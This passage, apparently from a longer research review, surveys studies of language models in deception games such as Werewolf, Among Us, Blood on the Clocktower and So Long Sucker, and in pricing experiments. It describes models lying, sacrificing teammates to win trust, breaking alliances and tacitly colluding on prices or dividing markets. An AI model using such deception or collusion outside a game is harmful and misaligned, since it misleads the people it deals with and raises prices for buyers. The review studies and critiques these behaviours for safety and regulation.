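| Grok 4 | −5.3 | −6.2 to −4.4 |
| GPT-5 mini | −6.8 | −7.9 to −5.6 |

The ratings span only seven points, probably in part because a model's result also depends on its teammates. The ranking differs a lot from the one in poker, where Gemini 3 Pro came eighth and Grok 4 third.

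The two Gemini models did well both as werewolves and on the village side, and GPT-5 mini did badly in every role. Among the mid-ranked models, the most distinctive weakness was in playing the seer, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast both did poorly. A seer knows part of the truth and has to make others believe it, preferably without becoming the werewolves' next victim, but doesn't need to lie or spot lies.

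Counting votes against werewolves hardly distinguished the models' ability to detect lies, since about 65% of identifications were correct for every model. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues explain that players tend to settle on a target during the discussion because a player who disagrees attracts suspicion. A vote may therefore reflect the group's decision rather than the player's own belief. *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* (2026) uses a more direct method, measuring an observing model's beliefs about the accuser and the accused before and after each accusation.

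### Lying, catching liars and being believed

*Deceive, Detect, and Disclose* (Costa and Vicente, 2025) simplifies Werewolf to measure separately the skills that a full-length game mixes together. This version, Mini-Mafia, has a mafioso (the equivalent of a werewolf), a detective and two villagers. On the only night, the mafioso kills a villager and the detective learns who the mafioso is. The three survivors then talk for two rounds and vote. The mafioso and the detective normally vote against each other, so the remaining villager decides the game.

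If $p$ is the mafioso's chance of winning, Costa and Vicente's model is

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = v\,(m - d) ,$$

where $m$ is the mafioso's skill at deceiving, $d$ is the detective's skill at getting the truth across, and $v$ is how strongly the villager responds to the difference. If $v$ is 0, or if $m$ and $d$ are equal, the villager is guessing and $p$ is 50%.

The parameter $v$ measures how reliably a villager sides with the more persuasive speaker, which is not quite the "ability to detect" it is called. Raising $v$ from 1 to 2 cuts the mafioso's chance of winning from 27% to 12% when the detective is more convincing ($m - d = -1$), but raises it from 73% to 88% when the mafioso is more convincing ($m - d = 1$). Siding with the more persuasive speaker is a good policy only if honest players tend to be more persuasive.

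Ten models, mostly from 2025, played 14,000 games. The formula's predictions for combinations of models not used to fit it had 77% less error than always guessing 50%, although the same model filled at least two of the three roles in every combination. As villagers, Grok 3 Mini voted correctly in 85.7% of games and Claude Sonnet 4 in 50.6%, about the same as tossing a coin.

In one game, Claude Sonnet 4 was a villager named Alice. The detective, Diana, announced that she had investigated Bob and found he was the mafioso. Bob replied that her claim was suspiciously convenient. Claude wrote that Bob sounded defensive and that it was leaning towards believing Diana, but then voted against her, and the mafioso won. Speaking order also affected results, though it shouldn't matter, and detectives won 7 percentage points more often when they spoke last.

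The 85.7% success rate in detection also depends partly on the mafioso lying badly. Bob could have reversed Diana's story by claiming that he was the detective and had found that she was the mafioso. Alice would then have had little reason to believe one over the other.

GPT-5 Mini was the best detective in Mini-Mafia. It revealed what it knew in the first round in 99.8% of games, whereas Llama 3.1 8B never revealed it in 70% of games. Yet GPT-5 Mini ranked last on Game Arena, where it also did poorly as a seer. One likely reason is that Mini-Mafia has no second night, so a detective risks nothing by speaking up immediately, while a Game Arena seer who does the same may be killed that night.

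### Are newer models better at lying than at catching lies?

In *Hoodwinked* (2023), a text-based game in which one player secretly kills the others and then has to avoid being voted out, the more advanced model did better as the killer in 18 of 24 comparisons.

*Among Us* (Golechha and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) compared models' skill at lying with their skill at catching liars. The models played a text version of the video game of the same name, in which five crewmates do tasks around a map while two impostors pretend to do tasks and kill crewmates. When someone reports a body, the players talk and vote. The prompt gave the rules and the goal, but no examples of lying or instructions to lie. Eighteen models available in April 2025 played 2,054 games, and each received a deception Elo rating for its results as an impostor and a detection Elo rating for its results as a crewmate.

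Models trained to reason, such as DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were much better impostors than the other models but not much better crewmates. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso conclude that as frontier models advance, they get better at deceiving faster than they get better at detecting deception.

This conclusion may not hold generally, because the design exaggerates the difference. An impostor has one teammate and a crewmate has four, and the researchers assigned models to seats at random. A strong model therefore has less influence on the result as a crewmate than as an impostor, which would pull the detection ratings closer together even if the models differed equally in both skills. Impostors also win if the game reaches 50 steps, so a model can gain deception Elo because the crew completed their tasks slowly. In a separate set of 400 games between two older models, Llama 3.3 70B was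 the better impostor and the smaller Phi-4 the better crewmate, but this asymmetry comes from only one pair of models.

An impostor's win doesn't show that lying caused it, either. In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) ran 1,100 games of Among Us with Llama 3.2, using four to eight players per game, and classified what the players said. Impostors rarely told outright lies and mostly equivocated, giving vague or hedged answers that they could later deny. They equivocated more under suspicion, but equivocation had no reliable link to winning. The crew's chances of winning depended mostly on how many impostors there were and whether the crew voted anyone out, while the amount of discussion made almost no difference.

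Milkowski and Weninger suggest that the vagueness comes from a conflict between training for truthfulness and the pressure to win. A simpler explanation is that Llama 3.2, an older family of mostly small models, can't sustain a convincing lie, although the newest models can.

### Conspiracies in Blood on the Clocktower

In Blood on the Clocktower, a more complicated relative of Werewolf, every player has a role with a special power, and even honest players may have received false information. The evil team includes a Demon, who kills at night, and helpers called minions. The good team wins by executing the Demon. *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win* (Patel, 2026) reports on 386 games in which copies of one model formed the good team and copies of another formed the evil team. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster, ran this as his own project and spent about $20,000 on model fees.

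GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, had the highest rating, about 430 Elo points above Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. Under the Elo formula, that lead implies winning 92% of games. Patel gives 92% as Astra's win rate against Opus 4.6, but the figure looks like a conversion from the ratings. The 386 games were spread over all the pairings, so the two models may not have played each other very often.

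Astra's skill shows in a game it played as the evil team against Claude Opus 5.5. Its Demon, a player called Harper, claimed to be the Investigator, a good role that receives clues about who is evil. Harper's teammate Alex was the Baron, a minion whose power doesn't require staying alive. Alex privately suggested that Harper accuse him, since he was expendable and a good player might confirm the accusation later. Harper accused him, and the good team executed him. Then the Undertaker, a good player who learns the roles of executed players, truthfully announced that Alex had been the Baron. This convinced the good team that Harper was the Investigator. Harper became the most trusted player and kept killing until evil won.

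The accusation and the Undertaker's confirmation were both true, so checking either would only have made Harper look more honest. To see through the plan, the good team had to consider that an evil player might sacrifice a teammate to gain trust.

In another game, Opus 5.5 played evil against Opus 4.6. The good team had correctly identified the Demon, but one minion had the power to become the new Demon if the old one died. Another player was the Saint, whose execution would make evil win immediately. The minion joined the calls to execute the Demon and argued that if the game continued afterwards, the Saint must have been lying and the town should execute the Saint next. The Saint agreed, convinced that the game would end, but the minion's power guaranteed that it would continue.

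Both plans depend on predicting what the good players will infer from an event that hasn't happened yet, which goes well beyond the vague denials in Milkowski and Weninger's games. Patel picked these examples because they impressed him, so they don't show how often such plans succeed. He writes that the games also revealed limits in the models' reasoning and strategy over long periods.

Making each team from copies of one model avoids unequal teammates, but it may make conspiracies easier, because a minion's suggestion is likely to make sense to another copy. The overall rating also combines skill at deceiving with skill at detecting deception. Clocktower Radio, a separate project that plays each pair of models on both sides, lists separate win rates for the good and evil teams. In May 2026, Kimi K2.6 and MiMo-V2.5-Pro had almost equal ratings, but Kimi won 76% of games as good and 74% as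 evil, while MiMo won 88% as good and 58% as evil. These results come from 34 and 26 matches, so the difference could be partly luck.

### Alliances when only one player can win

Players in Diplomacy can have a reason to betray their allies, unlike the werewolves in Werewolf. In this board game about rival powers in Europe, players negotiate alliances that nothing enforces, then write their moves in secret. Cicero, a system that Meta built in 2022 specifically for Diplomacy, reached human-level play by combining a language model with a separate method for strategic planning. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues list it among the landmarks of game-playing AI. Since 2025, researchers have also entered general-purpose models in the game.

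The strongest general models can far outperform the rest in games of this kind. Murphy (2026) ran 999 games of Agent Island, in which models cooperate, argue and compete until one of them wins. Among 49 models, GPT-5.5 had an estimated skill of 5.64, compared with 3.10 for the next best. Like deception Elo, this estimate measures winning, which may depend more on persuasion or good timing than on lying.

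Betrayal is harder to avoid in So Long Sucker, which John Nash and three other game theorists designed in 1950. Four players place and capture coloured chips. They need allies to avoid elimination, but only one can win. In January 2026, a developer ran 146 games between four models, plus 16 in which copies of Gemini 3 Flash filled every seat. *We Made AI Play a 1950s Betrayal Game*, an account of these games on the developer's own site, has attracted attention for claiming that deception becomes more effective as games get more complex and that Gemini manipulates only weaker opponents.

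The first claim is based on a reversal between short games, with 3 chips per player, and long games, with 7. A chart on the developer's results page, *Deception Scales*, shows Gemini's win rate rising from 9% to 90% in games where the players could talk, but the table on the same page gives 9% as the result for silent games.

| Win rate | 3 chips, silent | 3 chips, talking | 7 chips, silent | 7 chips, talking |
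|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9% | 35% | 70% | 90% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 67% | 33% | 20% | 10% |
| Kimi K2 | 5% | 16% | 10% | 0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 19% | 16% | 0% | 0% |

Gemini does much better in long games, whether or not the players can talk. This weakens the claim about deception, because lies in conversation can't explain a rise from 9% to 70% in silent games. Talking may have helped in the long games, but the percentages are consistent with only ten games in each setting, so the difference between 70% and 90% could be two games.

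Gemini misled its opponents in conversation. In its best-known scheme, it offered to hold an ally's chips in what it called an "alliance bank" and promised to return them later. It then declared the bank closed and won.

The developer's counts of deception are less reliable. They include 107 cases in which a model's private notes contradicted its public statements, but nine of these are attributed to GPT-OSS, which never used the private-notes tool according to the same page. The developer also counts "gaslighting phrases" such as "as promised" and "look at the board", which an honest ally might use too. *Tells of a Lying Machine* (2026), a study of Werewolf dialogue in Chinese, more cautiously treats its language measures as candidate measures of deception, because earlier research doesn't establish that they work for language models.

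The claim about weaker opponents comes from the 16 games between copies of Gemini. In those games, the alliance bank never appeared, mentions of "rotation" rose from 12 to 377, and each copy won about a quarter of the time. The developer concludes that Gemini cooperates when it expects cooperation in return and exploits weak opponents. It's also possible that four copies tend to propose the same turn-taking arrangement and so accept it easily, without judging anyone's strength. Testing Gemini against a different model of equal strength would help distinguish these explanations.

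The developer then put the game online. In 605 completed games, each with one person against three models, people won 88.4%, compared with the 25% expected if all four players were equally good. Gemini won only 3.7%. The developer takes this to mean that the models' deception works on other models but not on people. But the experiment didn't measure whether people believed the lies, and the models also aimed 86% of their captures at each other, compared with the 67% expected if they had picked among their three opponents at random.

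People also abandoned most of the games they started. The developer argues that this didn't inflate the human win rate, because only 0.7% of the people who quit after at least one turn had been eliminated. But 98% of them left before anyone was eliminated, so some may have been losing. Even so, people won 88.4% of the games they finished, so these particular models were almost certainly poor opponents for them.

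### Does lying in a game say anything about honesty elsewhere?

Werewolf players agree to be lied to. A werewolf who answers every question truthfully is playing badly, and few people would trust a friend less for lying well in the game. On this view, a model that lies as an impostor is following instructions, as it would be if a user asked it to write a villain's dialogue. Shanahan and colleagues (2023), cited in *Tells of a Lying Machine*, similarly describe what a chatbot does as role play.

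The best evidence for this view is that lying depends heavily on the role. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso found that models almost never lied as crewmates, although the same models lied as impostors. For *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of methods for detecting deception, researchers needed examples of crewmates lying in Among Us. Such lies were so rare that the researchers produced all 1,616 examples by telling the models to assert a specific falsehood.

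But crewmates also have a good reason to be truthful, because their team wins by sharing accurate information. Their honesty is equally consistent with a model that avoids lying unless a game permits it and a model that says whatever helps it reach its goal. To tell these apart, we'd need a situation in which a lie would help but the model has no permission to lie.

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso argue that games are still better evidence than most alternatives. Many tests of deception use text that the model didn't write, or force a persona or situation on it to make it lie. In their version of Among Us, the model has a goal and works out for itself that deceiving others would help. This resembles the realistic risk of a company giving an agent a sales target without mentioning lying. The game's fame weakens the comparison, because a model that has read about Among Us knows that impostors are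 allowed and expected to lie, even if the prompt doesn't say so.

The researchers also trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, on factual questions that Phi-4 answered after being told to pretend to be honest or dishonest. Without any training on Among Us, the probe ranked deceptive play in the game above honest play more than 95% of the time. Some of the model's internal activity therefore seems to be common to both situations.

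This is weaker support for a link with real dishonesty than it appears, because the training examples were a kind of role play, and a probe that recognises pretending would do well on both those examples and the game. The label for deception also overlapped heavily with the impostor role, so the probe may have detected which team the model was on. *Telling FIBS* addresses the second problem by labelling roles and statements separately and including examples of impostors telling the truth and crewmates lying. A probe that detects lies should respond to lying crewmates but not to truthful impostors.

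The agents' behaviour, whether honest or deceptive, may also not come from the language model itself. *Lies We Can See* (2026), which introduces a version of Among Us inside Minecraft, points out that most studies test one fixed combination of prompt, memory and planning tools. Their findings could be due to that combination rather than the model.

The games are much better evidence of what models can do than of what they are inclined to do. A team of agents that can sacrifice a member to protect its cover story could presumably do something similar outside a game, if it had a reason to. Whether the rules permitted the lie doesn't matter when judging ability. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues make a related argument that Werewolf is a safe place to test how well models manipulate and resist manipulation.

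Evidence about whether models are inclined to lie has to come from settings where lying isn't part of the rules, such as simulations in which businesses can break agreements with each other. Among Us could also provide such evidence if researchers kept the roles and payoffs the same but told every player that false statements are against the rules. If impostors then stopped lying, a good explanation would be that they had lied before because the game allowed it. If they kept lying, it would be much harder to dismiss the lies as part of the game.

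## When language models set prices against each other, do they compete or collude?

Two sellers can keep prices high without lying or even exchanging a message, as long as each expects the other to answer a price cut with one of its own. In the main pricing experiments with language models, the agents see prices and profits but have no way to talk, so any collusion has to be tacit. (In simulated businesses where agents can email each other, some have formed open cartels.)

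### The standard market

Most of the experiments use a market that Calvano and colleagues used in 2020 to study Q-learning, an older method in which a program learns by trial and error how profitable each price is. Two sellers set prices at the same time and then see the results, for hundreds of rounds. Each unit costs $1 to make. The products differ slightly, so the cheaper seller attracts more buyers but not all of them, and some people buy nothing.

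In the version used by Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, a seller $i$ that charges $p_i$ sells

$$q_i = 100 \cdot \frac{e^{(2-p_i)/0.25}}{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25} + e^{(2-p_2)/0.25} + 1}$$

units and earns a profit of $(p_i - 1)\,q_i$. The 1 in the denominator represents the option of not buying. The 0.25 reflects how different the products seem to buyers, and a smaller number would make more of them switch over the same gap in price.

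Both sellers charge about $1.47 at the Nash equilibrium of a single round. A monopolist who owned both would charge about $1.92. The table shows what happens at each of these prices, and when seller A undercuts while B stays at the monopoly price.

| | A's price | B's price | A's sales | B's sales | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | $1.473 | $1.473 | 47.1 | 47.1 | 22.29 | 22.29 |
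| Monopoly prices | $1.925 | $1.925 | 36.5 | 36.5 | 33.75 | 33.75 |
| A undercuts | $1.660 | $1.925 | 62.4 | 21.6 | 41.17 | 19.99 |

A sells 26 more units by undercutting B. It takes 15 of these sales from B, which is the zero-sum part of the contest, and makes the other 11 to people who would have bought nothing. The combined profit falls from 67.50 to 61.16, and to 44.58 if B's response brings both prices down to the competitive level. Because the total changes, a price war is general-sum, like the earlier example of the two shops.

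Economists often summarise a result by placing the observed profit $\pi$ between these two benchmarks:

$$\Delta = \frac{\pi - \pi^{N}}{\pi^{M} - \pi^{N}} ,$$

where $\pi^N$ is the competitive profit and $\pi^M$ the monopoly profit. A seller earning 28 per round has an index of about 0.5. The index can mislead when prices rise above the monopoly level, because profit then falls again. A low value can mean that buyers are getting a good deal or that they are paying far too much.

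### How retaliation can hold prices up

A's undercut adds 7.42 to its profit in the first round. If B answers by charging the competitive price from then on, A loses 11.46 in every later round. Whether the undercut is worthwhile depends on A's discount factor $\delta$, which is how much a dollar of profit in the next round is worth to it now. With $\pi^D$ as the profit from undercutting, A does better to keep its price high if

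$$\delta \ge \frac{\pi^{D} - \pi^{M}}{\pi^{D} - \pi^{N}} = \frac{41.17 - 33.75}{41.17 - 22.29} \approx 0.39 .$$

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) derives this condition in a simplified model where sellers can choose only the collusive or the competitive price. It also extends the condition to a rival that notices an undercut only with probability $\rho$. In the market above, the threshold becomes $7.42/(7.42 + 11.46\rho)$. If B notices one undercut in ten, A needs a discount factor of at least 0.87, and if B never notices, no discount factor below 1 is high enough.

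The theory shows only that patient sellers can sustain high prices. Competitive pricing in every round is also an equilibrium of the repeated game, and so are many outcomes in between. Researchers have to simulate the market to find out which of these outcomes language models reach.

### What happened when GPT-4 set the prices

Fish and colleagues ran the pricing experiment with two copies of GPT-4 in the winter of 2023–24, with 300 rounds in each run. In every round, the prompt gave each agent its cost, both sellers' recent prices, its own sales and profits, and its own notes from the previous round. The prompt left out the demand formula and the fact that the competitor was a program. Each agent's task was to maximise long-run profit, with no suggestion that it should cooperate or retaliate.

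The researchers compared two versions of the prompt in 21 runs each. The cautious version reminded the agent not to take actions that "undermine profitability". The aggressive version encouraged the agent to consider risky options and mentioned that pricing below the competitor usually sells more. With the aggressive prompt, the average price over the last 50 rounds was $1.69 and the average profit was 28.6, for an index of 0.55. With the cautious prompt, prices were much higher, sometimes above the monopoly price, and profits were close to the monopoly level.

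When the researchers asked whether a lower price would sell more, agents with either prompt answered yes all 20 times. The cautious agents therefore had this fact about the market, and the wording changed what they focused on. A merchant who wrote the cautious prompt would have no reason to suspect this effect, and asking the model wouldn't help, because when GPT-4 was asked such a question, it said it would not help anyone collude.

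When the researchers paired a cautious agent with an aggressive one, the aggressive agent earned more. But two cautious agents earned more than two aggressive ones. A firm choosing a prompt may therefore be tempted to make its agent aggressive, just as a firm setting a price may be tempted to undercut its rivals.

The result partly held when the researchers repeated the cautious condition with GPT-5.2, a newer model, in February 2026. The average price was $1.79 and the average profit was 27.19, for an index of 0.43. The median run had an index of 0.60. GPT-5.2 still priced well above the competitive level, but it turned high prices into profit less successfully than GPT-4 had with the same prompt.

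### Were the agents afraid of a price war?

Fish and colleagues searched the 88,419 sentences in the GPT-4 agents' plans. Only 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. Those 221 are only about one in 400 of all the sentences, so the text alone is weak evidence.

The researchers therefore tested whether such a sentence affects prices. They returned to an early round of a finished run, replaced the agent's notes with a single sentence about avoiding a price war, and had it choose a price again. Over 3,024 trials, prices rose by an average of 3.9 cents. When they inserted a sentence about undercutting instead, prices fell by 3.8 cents. They deleted the agent's other notes in both cases, so the deletion can't explain why prices moved in opposite directions. Worry about price wars pushes prices up, but the effect of one sentence is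 under a tenth of the 45-cent gap between the competitive and monopoly prices.

Evidence that the agents retaliated is weaker. Fish and colleagues estimated that when a competitor cut its price by 10 cents, a cautious agent cut its own by about 1 cent in the next round, and an aggressive agent by about 0.2 cents. Agents also tended to stay near their previous price, so the response lasted for several rounds.

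The researchers describe this pattern as consistent with reward and punishment, but the punishment is far too mild to deter a price cut. Suppose A cut its price from $1.925 to $1.66 and kept it there. By these estimates, a cautious B would eventually come down only to about $1.87, and A would earn about 39 per round instead of 33.75. The agents seem to have avoided undercutting to prevent retaliation that mostly would not have come. However, the estimates are based on small price movements, and a large, sudden cut might have provoked a much stronger reaction. The researchers could test this by forcing one agent to undercut.

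### Pairing sellers that differ

Two copies of one model with the same instructions may settle on a price unusually easily, so Keppo and colleagues varied the sellers, mostly using a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. The prompt stated each seller's discount factor, 0.95 for a patient seller and 0 for a short-sighted one. A run ended when the prices had stayed within 5% of each other for 100 rounds, or after 1,000 rounds. The table gives the averages over ten runs.

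| Sellers | Price | Above $1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| Two patient | $1.80 | 22% |
| Two short-sighted | $1.47 | 0% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | $1.62 | 10% |
| Two patient, one unable to see its rival's prices | $1.58 | 7% |
| Two patient, one a smaller model | $1.78 | 21% |
| One patient, one Q-learner that keeps learning* | $1.58 | 8% |
| One patient, one Q-learner that has stopped learning* | $1.51 | 2% |
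| Three patient | $2.00 | 36% |
| Four patient | $1.63 | 11% |
| Five patient* | $1.51 | 3% |

In the rows with an asterisk, prices never settled, and the figure is the average of the lowest price in the final round.

A 22% increase, to $1.80, is enough to give two sellers who both charge that price a profit index of 0.9, because profit changes little near the monopoly price. When both charge $1.62, the index is about 0.5.

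Patience moved prices in the direction theory predicts, but a seller that cares only about the present should undercut until the price reaches $1.47, and the mixed pair stayed at $1.62. When Fish and colleagues told GPT-4 agents that profit received sooner is always preferable to profit received later, the average price barely moved, from $1.689 to $1.685. That instruction fits any discount factor below 1, and a seller needs a factor of only about 0.39 to sustain the monopoly price. Keppo and colleagues, by contrast, told their short-sighted sellers to ignore the future completely. The findings are compatible if mild impatience makes little difference and extreme impatience makes a lot.

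In the run that Keppo and colleagues describe in detail, one seller couldn't see its rival's prices and kept its own price at about $1.60. The rival tried $1.65, got no response, and settled at $1.55. This is close to what the theory predicts, since a seller can't punish an undercut it can't see.

Keppo and colleagues also conclude that pairing a language model with a Q-learner disrupts collusion entirely. Their test for stable prices supports this, but high prices affect buyers about the same whether or not the prices are stable. With a Q-learner that kept learning, even the lower of the two final prices averaged 8% above the competitive level, about the same as when one seller lacked data.

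The figures for three or more sellers understate the overpricing because they compare prices with the competitive price for two sellers, and the competitive price falls as sellers are added. The demand formula gives about $1.37 for three sellers, $1.33 for four and $1.31 for five. Measured against these, prices were 46%, 23% and 15% too high, so extra competitors reduced the overpricing but didn't eliminate it. The three sellers charged $2.00, exactly what a monopolist who owned all three would charge.

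Fish et al. and Keppo et al. both found that differences between sellers could lower prices, but that prices usually stayed above the competitive level. Their results are closer than their descriptions suggest, as Fish et al. call high prices robust and Keppo et al. call collusion fragile.

A smaller experiment with GPT-5-mini, a commercial model from 2025, makes it harder to call this collusion fragile. Two patient sellers charged $2.31, well above the monopoly price. If both charged that amount, each would earn about 24, for an index of only 0.14. The average price fell to $2.00 when one seller was short-sighted and to $2.09 when one lacked data. Keppo and colleagues count both drops as weaker collusion, but sellers charging these prices would earn about 33 and 32, so the differences between sellers probably made high prices more profitable.

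### What the agent gets to see

A stricter test is a market with identical products, where the cheaper seller gets every customer. If one seller charges noticeably more than cost, the other can charge slightly less and take all the customers, so the competitive price is almost equal to cost. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) first tested seven conventional learning algorithms against one another. Most pairs ended near cost, though some took millions of rounds.

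The researchers then deployed language models in two ways. A full-record agent worked much as in Fish and colleagues' experiment, choosing a price every round after reading the raw history, including the rival's prices. A summary agent decided only once every 25 rounds. It read a summary of its results and gave probabilities for a list of prices, and a program used those probabilities to draw the prices for the next 25 rounds. The summary agent is much cheaper to run, so a real firm might well prefer it.

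Two full-record agents kept prices high even in this market, while two summary agents soon cut theirs to near cost. To find the cause, the researchers changed one component at a time in the market with differing products. Prices stayed high when the agent gave probabilities instead of a single price. Hiding the rival's prices and summarising the history lowered prices the most. Agents discussed the rival or its likely response in 96% to 99% of their written notes when they saw raw histories and the rival's prices, but in only 3% to 6% when they saw summaries and the rival's prices were hidden. Each condition had only five runs, which varied widely, so the direction of these effects is more reliable than their size.

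Competitive behaviour in the summary agents may not involve any intention to compete. Bichler and colleagues could imitate them with a simple rule that gives each price $k$ on the list a score,

$$S_k = v_k - \beta_{\text{fail}}\,\phi_k - \beta_{\text{loc}}\,(k - m)_+ ,$$

where $v_k$ is recent profit at that price, $\phi_k$ counts recent failures, and the last term penalises prices above $m$, the one the agent has used most lately. The rule favours high scores but also keeps much of the agent's previous mixture. The fitted penalty for failures was close to zero, so the downward drift comes from a reluctance to try higher prices. An agent like this lowers its price when that pays and seldom climbs back.

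Firms would still have a reason to use summary agents. These agents earned 71% to 72% of the two sellers' combined profit over 2,000 rounds against each of four conventional algorithms, mostly by undercutting opponents that were slow to learn. Full-record agents also did well against some algorithms, but one algorithm that uses its rival's prices set its own price just below theirs and took 71% of the combined profit.

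These pairings weaken Keppo and colleagues' suggestion that a variety of algorithms would protect buyers, because the effect of mixing algorithms depends on which ones are in the market. In one run, a full-record agent faced a program that raises its price one step after a round with a sale and lowers it one step otherwise. The agent matched the program's price from the third round, so they split the customers and the program kept raising its price. Both reached the highest allowed price in round 21 and stayed there. Keppo and colleagues' Q-learner jumped between prices, so the language model had no similar pattern to follow.

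Hiding prices from only one seller doesn't guarantee competition either. Bichler and colleagues paired an agent that saw the full record with one that saw only summaries, without its rival's prices, but could choose its own price every round. The first agent set a high price, and the second learned to price just below it. Occasionally the first agent cut its price to win customers, then raised it again. Prices never settled, but both sellers could keep them well above cost.

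### Dividing up the market

Sellers of several goods can also avoid competition by dividing the markets between them. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (Lin, Ojha and colleagues, 2024) studies two firms that each decide how much to produce of two goods. The price of each good is $100 - Q/2$, where $Q$ is the total amount of that good on sale. One firm makes the first good for 40 per unit and the second for 50, and the other firm's costs are reversed.

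In a single round, the competitive equilibrium is for each firm to sell about 47 units of the good it makes more cheaply and 27 of the other. Both goods then cost 63.3, and each firm earns 1,444. If each firm makes only its cheaper good, it does best by selling 60 units at a price of 70, which earns it 1,800. Each firm would then have a modest incentive to return to its rival's market. Selling 20 units there would earn it an extra 200, but the rival would lose 600 and have good reason to do the same in return.

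Lin and colleagues ran pairs of identical models for 50 rounds. In a typical run, the GPT-4.1 agents divided the markets completely between them, and neither re-entered a market it had left. Buyers' surplus, the difference between what buyers were willing to pay and what they paid, was 73% of its competitive level. Perfect monopolies would have reduced it to 67%.

Some specialisation is sensible here, because each firm gives up the good it makes less efficiently. The result is more convincing with costs of 49 and 50, where GPT-4.1 agents still divided the market even though competition would leave both firms selling nearly equal amounts of each good. Many of the six models tested, all from 2024 and 2025, divided the market, but only a few held back production enough to hurt buyers. Market concentration alone is therefore not sufficient evidence of harm.

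Lin and colleagues infer that the agents stayed away because they understood that re-entry would bring retaliation. But the agents may instead have lacked information about the markets they had left. The prompt included only the last 15 rounds of market data, so an agent that had left a market earlier no longer had any figures on what it could earn there, unless it had kept them in its notes. Since neither agent went back, nobody knows whether the other would have retaliated.

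### Can an instruction, a rule or a certificate prevent it?

Telling agents not to collude is the easiest remedy, but the evidence on it conflicts. When Keppo and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini this instruction, the average price between two patient sellers fell from $2.31 to $1.04, which is almost cost and far below the competitive price of $1.47. Each seller would earn about 2 per round at that price, compared with 22 under normal competition. Either one could have more than tripled its profit by raising its price to $1.33 while its rival's price stayed the same. Buyers benefit, but competing sellers would not normally price this low, and few firms would keep using the prompt. Short-sighted GPT-5-mini sellers set about the same price without the instruction, so the model may be bad at finding the competitive price in this market.

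*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) reports a very different result in the same market for a small, 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. An instruction to avoid collusion raised the average price from $1.67 to $1.90, while the profit index fell from 0.44 to 0.19. Two sellers steadily charging $1.90 would have an index of almost 1, so these sellers must have set erratic or very unequal prices, and the lower index does not show that the instruction worked. Adding Wikipedia's definition of a cartel raised the average price to $2.07. A warning that both behaviour and thoughts would be monitored lowered it to $1.57.

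The difference may come from the models' ability, the exact wording, or both. An instruction not to collude doesn't specify what to charge, and an agent without the demand formula has to guess a competitive price. Even if a prompt worked reliably, firms may have no incentive to use it and regulators may be unable to check whether they do, as Keppo and colleagues note.

Another approach is to limit what sellers know about each other. Keppo and colleagues connect their findings to the US Justice Department's settlement with RealPage, whose pricing software used competitors' non-public data. The experiments support that kind of restriction, but it would be much harder to apply in online retail, where rivals' prices are public.

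Enforced rules attach consequences to what agents do instead of relying on their instructions. *Institutional AI* (2026) applies such rules to collusion in Lin and colleagues' two-good market, using what it calls public governance graphs. In the figures above, dividing the market earns each firm 356 more per round than competing. To remove that gain, a fine would have to exceed 356 if it were imposed every time firms divided the market, or 712 if it were imposed half the time.

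The harder problem is deciding what to punish. A rule against specialising would push firms to make goods that their rivals can make more cheaply. A rule based on total output would avoid this, since competing firms sell about 73 units of each good and colluding firms sell 60. But to calculate those figures, the regulator would have to know costs and demand, which is much harder in a real market than in a simulation. Rules aimed at rival sellers could also miss other arrangements. *Institutional AI* cites work by Affonso (2026) in which a platform and its sellers independently learned to exploit the biases of buyers' shopping agents.

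*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* proposes requiring agents to be certified before they make market decisions. It argues in part that a firm's prompt, though an obvious place to look for an intention to collude, can be a poor guide to what the agent will do. Fish and colleagues' cautious prompt is a good example.

A useful certification test would have to cover the whole deployment, including the prompt, memory and data, because Bichler and colleagues got both near-monopoly and near-competitive prices from similar models by changing what the agents could see. It would have to be repeated when any of these changed. It would also need a range of opponents, since an agent that undercuts a slow learner may settle into high prices with a copy of itself. And it should measure the prices buyers pay as well as the sellers' profits, since a test of profits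 alone could pass a pair of agents that charge more than a monopolist would.

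## What happens when they bargain, bid and trade in simulated markets?

In the pricing experiments, the buyers are a formula that responds to the prices the sellers set. When agents play the buyers too, both sides can make and refuse offers. Suppose a buyer values a good at $10 and a seller can supply it for $6. A sale creates a surplus of $4, and the price determines how the two sides split it. At $7, the buyer gains $3 and the seller $1. Any change in price between $6 and $10 moves money from one side to the other, so haggling over the price is zero-sum. The negotiation as a whole is general-sum, because neither side gains anything if they fail to agree. A tougher bargainer may get better prices but lose more sales.

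### How patience divides a surplus

In a model that the economist Ariel Rubinstein published in 1982, a buyer and a seller take turns making offers, and delay makes a deal worth less. Let $\delta_B$ and $\delta_S$ be their discount factors, which are higher for a more patient bargainer. Whoever makes an offer gives the other side exactly what it could get by refusing and making the next offer. If $s_B$ is the buyer's share of the surplus when the buyer proposes, and $s_S$ is the seller's share when the seller proposes, then

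$$1 - s_B = \delta_S\, s_S , \qquad 1 - s_S = \delta_B\, s_B , \qquad \text{so} \qquad s_B = \frac{1-\delta_S}{1-\delta_B\,\delta_S} .$$

If both discount factors are 0.9, a buyer who proposes first gets 53% of the $4 and pays $7.89. If the buyer's factor is only 0.4, the share drops to 16% and the price rises to $9.38, because the seller knows how much the buyer would lose by waiting.

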